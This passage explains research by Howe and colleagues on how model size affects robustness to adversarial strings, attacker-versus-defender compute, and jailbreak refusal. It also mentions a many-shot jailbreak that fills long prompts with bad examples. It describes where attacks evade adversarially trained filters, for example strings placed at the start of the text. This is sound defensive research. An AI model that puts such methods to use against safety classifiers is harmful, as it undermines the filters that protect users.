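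Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed. After training against adversarial strings added at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through, whereas smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably withstood strings at the beginning, so even in the largest models, adversarial training protected mainly against attacks similar to those used in training.

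Howe and colleagues measured how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on spam as the defender uses more computing for adversarial training. When they plotted the attacker's computing against the defender's on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 1/2, for example, and the defender doubled its computing, the attacker would need only 41% more. At each fixed model size, the attacker therefore gains when both sides double their computing.

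The curves for larger models were more favourable to the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. Part of the shift occurs because every attack has to run the model, and a larger model takes more compute to run. The comparison also doesn't account for the fact that the defender trains once, while the attacker repeats the search for each text. How much this helps the defender depends on how many successful attacks the attacker needs.

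These results apply most directly to classifiers, such as the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs. On the one task where models generated text in response to harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 models refused more reliably under attack. These models had already received safety training, so the result does not isolate the effect of size. Both model families are also well behind current ones, and developers now combine adversarial training with other defences.

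Howe and colleagues cite other work with mixed results. A 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues suggests that robustness reliably improves when a model computes for longer before it answers. In a 2024 study by Anil and colleagues, an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. This attack often works better on larger models, which can take in longer prompts and learn more from the examples in them.
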